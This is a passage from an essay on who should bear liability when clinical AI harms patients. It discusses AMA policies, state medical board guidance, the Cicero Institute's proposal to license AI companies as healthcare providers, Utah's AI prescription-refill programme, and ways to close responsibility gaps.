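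In its brief on liability, which followed on 29 October, the AMA divides accountability according to each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. It holds developers responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

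A dosing system trained only on data from adults might give a child too much of a drug. If the developer concealed the limits of its data, only the developer knew about them, and it should bear most of the liability. If the developer disclosed those limits and the hospital still installed the system on a children's ward, the hospital had the information and authority to prevent the harm. If the dose was ten times what any paediatrician would give and the doctor signed the order without reading it, she could also have prevented the harm. All three may be liable. The brief's criteria help determine each party's share, but a court would still have to settle the facts.

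In November the AMA adopted two more policies. The first rules out licensing AI as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*), and in a press release the AMA distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The second calls for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants to hold manufacturers and vendors responsible, along with hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. One of its examples is a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to check.

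The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, had put more of the responsibility on doctors. Its April 2024 guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, held that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It also said that they should be able to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation, and that they are accountable if a patient is harmed.

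The two positions partly concern different questions, since a licensing board decides whether a doctor is fit to practise and a civil court decides who should compensate the patient. A state could protect a doctor from paying damages and still let the board ask why she trusted the system. The positions conflict over a doctor who chose the system freely, used it as intended and harmed a patient. The federation would hold her accountable, while the AMA would have the patient sue the manufacturer.

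### A company with a licence

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, proposes making some AI companies healthcare providers in their own right. Under its model law, a state could license a company whose system diagnoses, treats and prescribes without a human supervising each case. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. The Iowa bill defined the provider as "a corporate or legal entity", so the company would hold the licence, not the software.

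The August version of the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) gives patients a good deal of protection on paper. The company owes its patients a professional duty of loyalty, and a patient who reasonably relies on its service can sue it as they would a doctor. The company must tell patients that they are dealing with an autonomous AI, carry malpractice insurance and post a bond of at least $50,000. It starts with a provisional licence, normally for two years, and must perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human to get a full one. The Cicero Institute argues that this gives patients recourse they lack with unregulated consumer apps. Patients can sometimes sue app makers too, but it is easier to sue a company that has admitted to practising medicine and has insurance.

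Some details of the bill weaken this protection. If the state takes too long over an application, a company that swears it meets the requirements automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days. During the trial period, the state would cap damages for pain and suffering if the company substantially complies with the law, except in cases such as gross negligence. The bill gives $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example of suitable insurance. If a company treated a million people a year and negligently caused $1 million of harm each to one in 100,000 of them, it would owe $10 million, more than that insurance would cover. But the bill requires insurance to reflect the number of patients, so a regulator could demand more.

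The patient would find it harder to get an explanation. The company must name an official to receive legal papers, but that person need not be a clinician. It must also name a doctor as medical director, but she oversees the system's scope and safety procedures rather than each patient's care, and the role alone does not make her liable for the system's outputs. The company must keep a record of each version of its system for two years so that inspectors can replay a decision. But this duty doesn't cover components the company cannot access, such as another company's language model, which may have made the diagnosis. The two years may also run out before a patient sues.

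The law would give the medical profession little power over AI providers or doctors' reliance on them. No other licensing board could restrict doctors' lawful reliance on a licensed AI provider, though boards could still discipline doctors for their independent conduct. A regulator would need the approval of two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor to limit what AI providers may do. Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents health workers, object that the law would weaken patient protections and erode the human relationships central to good care.

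Their objection is strongest for patients who would otherwise see a doctor. Someone facing a wait of months for a specialist may reasonably prefer care from an insured company to no care in the meantime. But the company would be liable for harm while being barely answerable for it. If the system killed him, his family could collect damages without ever meeting a person who had considered his case and could explain what happened.

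Utah has already tried something similar on a small scale with an AI refill programme, which began quietly in early 2026 and started a national argument over whether AI should do work that only doctors could do before (Scripps News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). Doctronic runs the programme under an agreement with the state's AI office and renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. When the programme was announced, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Doctronic said it had malpractice insurance that covered the AI.

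Refilling a prescription is a modest decision because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but suppose the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since then and the drug is now dangerous. His doctor prescribed it properly a year ago, and the pharmacist filled a valid prescription. Only the AI system decided that he should keep taking it. Doctronic's insurer might compensate him, but once human review ends, there may be no clinician who looked at his case that day. The company could name a doctor to read the record after any serious harm and talk to the patient. She could answer for the decision even though she didn't make it, as the head of a department sometimes answers for a colleague who has left.

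### Is the liability shield fair?

The AMA's shield looks fair if we start from control:

1. People should not have to pay for harm that they could neither foresee nor prevent.
2. Doctors who use AI as intended often cannot detect its errors.
3. Developers and hospitals are better able to find these errors and prevent them.
4. So developers and hospitals should pay for them.

Making developers rather than doctors pay for hidden flaws would also prevent more harm. A doctor who pays for such a flaw can at most become more careful with her own patients, but a developer can correct it for everyone. Developer liability would also stop companies from using doctors as moral crumple zones by writing contracts that leave every final decision to them.

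But malpractice law already protects a doctor who acted reasonably and could not have found the error, because she was not negligent. The shield only spares her the cost of a lawsuit and the risk of a wrong verdict. That is still useful, since Bernstein's mock jurors were harsh on a radiologist whose AI raised many false alarms. The shield makes more difference for a doctor who was careless. If using a system as intended includes checking its advice against the patient's record, the shield does not cover a doctor who skipped the check. If it only means entering the right data and following the answer, she may escape liability for an error she should have caught.

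The shield also seems to protect doctors only when they follow the AI. If a radiologist dismisses an AI alert that turns out to be right, the AI product did not injure the patient, so the radiologist's lawyers could not easily invoke the shield. Bernstein's radiologist would therefore still risk liability.

Suppose a doctor thinks it 70% likely that an AI system's advice is wrong. Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice would harm the patient equally, and either mistake would cost her $500,000. Her expected losses are:

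- **Following the advice:** 0.7 × $500,000 = $350,000
- **Rejecting it:** 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000

A doctor who thinks an AI's advice is probably wrong normally does better by rejecting it, and so does her patient. But if a legal shield removes any penalty for following bad advice, she does better by following it, even if she is 99% sure it is wrong. A court might decide that following advice she disbelieved was not the intended use, but it could rarely prove what she had believed. Most doctors would put the patient first anyway. Still, people in the Zurich experiment delegated far more when delegating shifted the punishment to someone else, which is a reason not to give doctors a similar incentive. A better law would give a doctor the same protection whether she followed or rejected the advice, if she recorded a sensible reason at the time.

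A less friendly reading is that doctors want to keep their authority and shed the risk that came with it. The AMA insists that only people can be licensed as physicians, partly on the grounds that patients need someone accountable. But if patients must see a doctor because she is accountable, they may wonder what they are paying for when they cannot hold her liable for what the AI did. The Cicero Institute makes a similar accusation against existing professions when it says that regulation should protect public health, not their economic interests. But as Bihorac points out, the institute's own damages cap and limits on regulators serve the interests of AI companies.

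Both readings have some truth, and which one fits depends largely on who chose the system. If a hospital imposes a system and the vendor won't disclose its error rates, the doctor lacks the authority and information that would justify holding her liable for hidden flaws. A doctor who chose the system for her own practice, knowing its limits, has both. The AMA's October brief leaves room to treat these cases differently, but a broad liability shield might not.

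Doctors also want more control. In the AMA's survey, 85% wanted to be consulted about, or responsible for, the adoption of AI in their practice. A profession that takes judgment seriously should want this. But the more of this authority doctors gain, the weaker their argument for the shield becomes. A committee of doctors that approves a diagnostic system for a hospital has accepted some responsibility for how well it works, even if the hospital's insurer pays the claims.

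### Sharing responsibility without blame

Dividing liability by control does not help when everyone was careful but a patient still died of an error that nobody could have prevented. Under the criteria in the AMA's brief, nobody would owe the patient's family anything.

Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby propose an answer in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023). In outline:

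1. Opaque medical AI can cause harm for which nobody is blameworthy.
2. Leaving these responsibility gaps open creates serious moral problems.
3. The people involved can close them by voluntarily taking on some responsibility for harms that were not their fault.
4. If they do so, doctors may use opaque AI in healthcare.

The fourth step needs a further condition, because a dangerous system is still unacceptable even if everyone involved has promised to answer for it. The proposal is most useful for systems that are good for patients overall but will occasionally fail in ways nobody can predict. It resembles Kiener's idea that people can make themselves answerable, but spreads the responsibility across everyone involved.

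Relying on the parties to volunteer is the weak point, because they are mostly pushing responsibility towards each other. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants regulators to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Doctors want to be shielded from liability. If everyone waits for someone else to accept responsibility, the family will probably turn to the doctor, because she is the only one they have met.

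The law could assign each party's share of responsibility. It could make developers pay for unpreventable errors even when they are blameless, since they profit from the system and can spread the cost over all their customers. Alternatively, a public fund could pay, as in New Zealand. Neither arrangement would label anyone a wrongdoer. The law could also require hospitals to investigate the error for the patient's family and give them the records of what the system recommended and why staff had trusted it.

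The doctor's share would be mostly answerability. She should tell the patient or his family that an AI system was involved, say what she checked and what she could not check, and report the error so that other hospitals hear of it. This may be easier if she is not afraid of being sued, because that fear gives doctors and their lawyers a reason to say as little as possible.

A legislature could therefore make the protection conditional. A doctor would not have to pay for an AI system's hidden errors if she had kept a record of her reasons, explained them to the patient and cooperated with the investigation. If she refused to explain herself, the patient could sue her as before.
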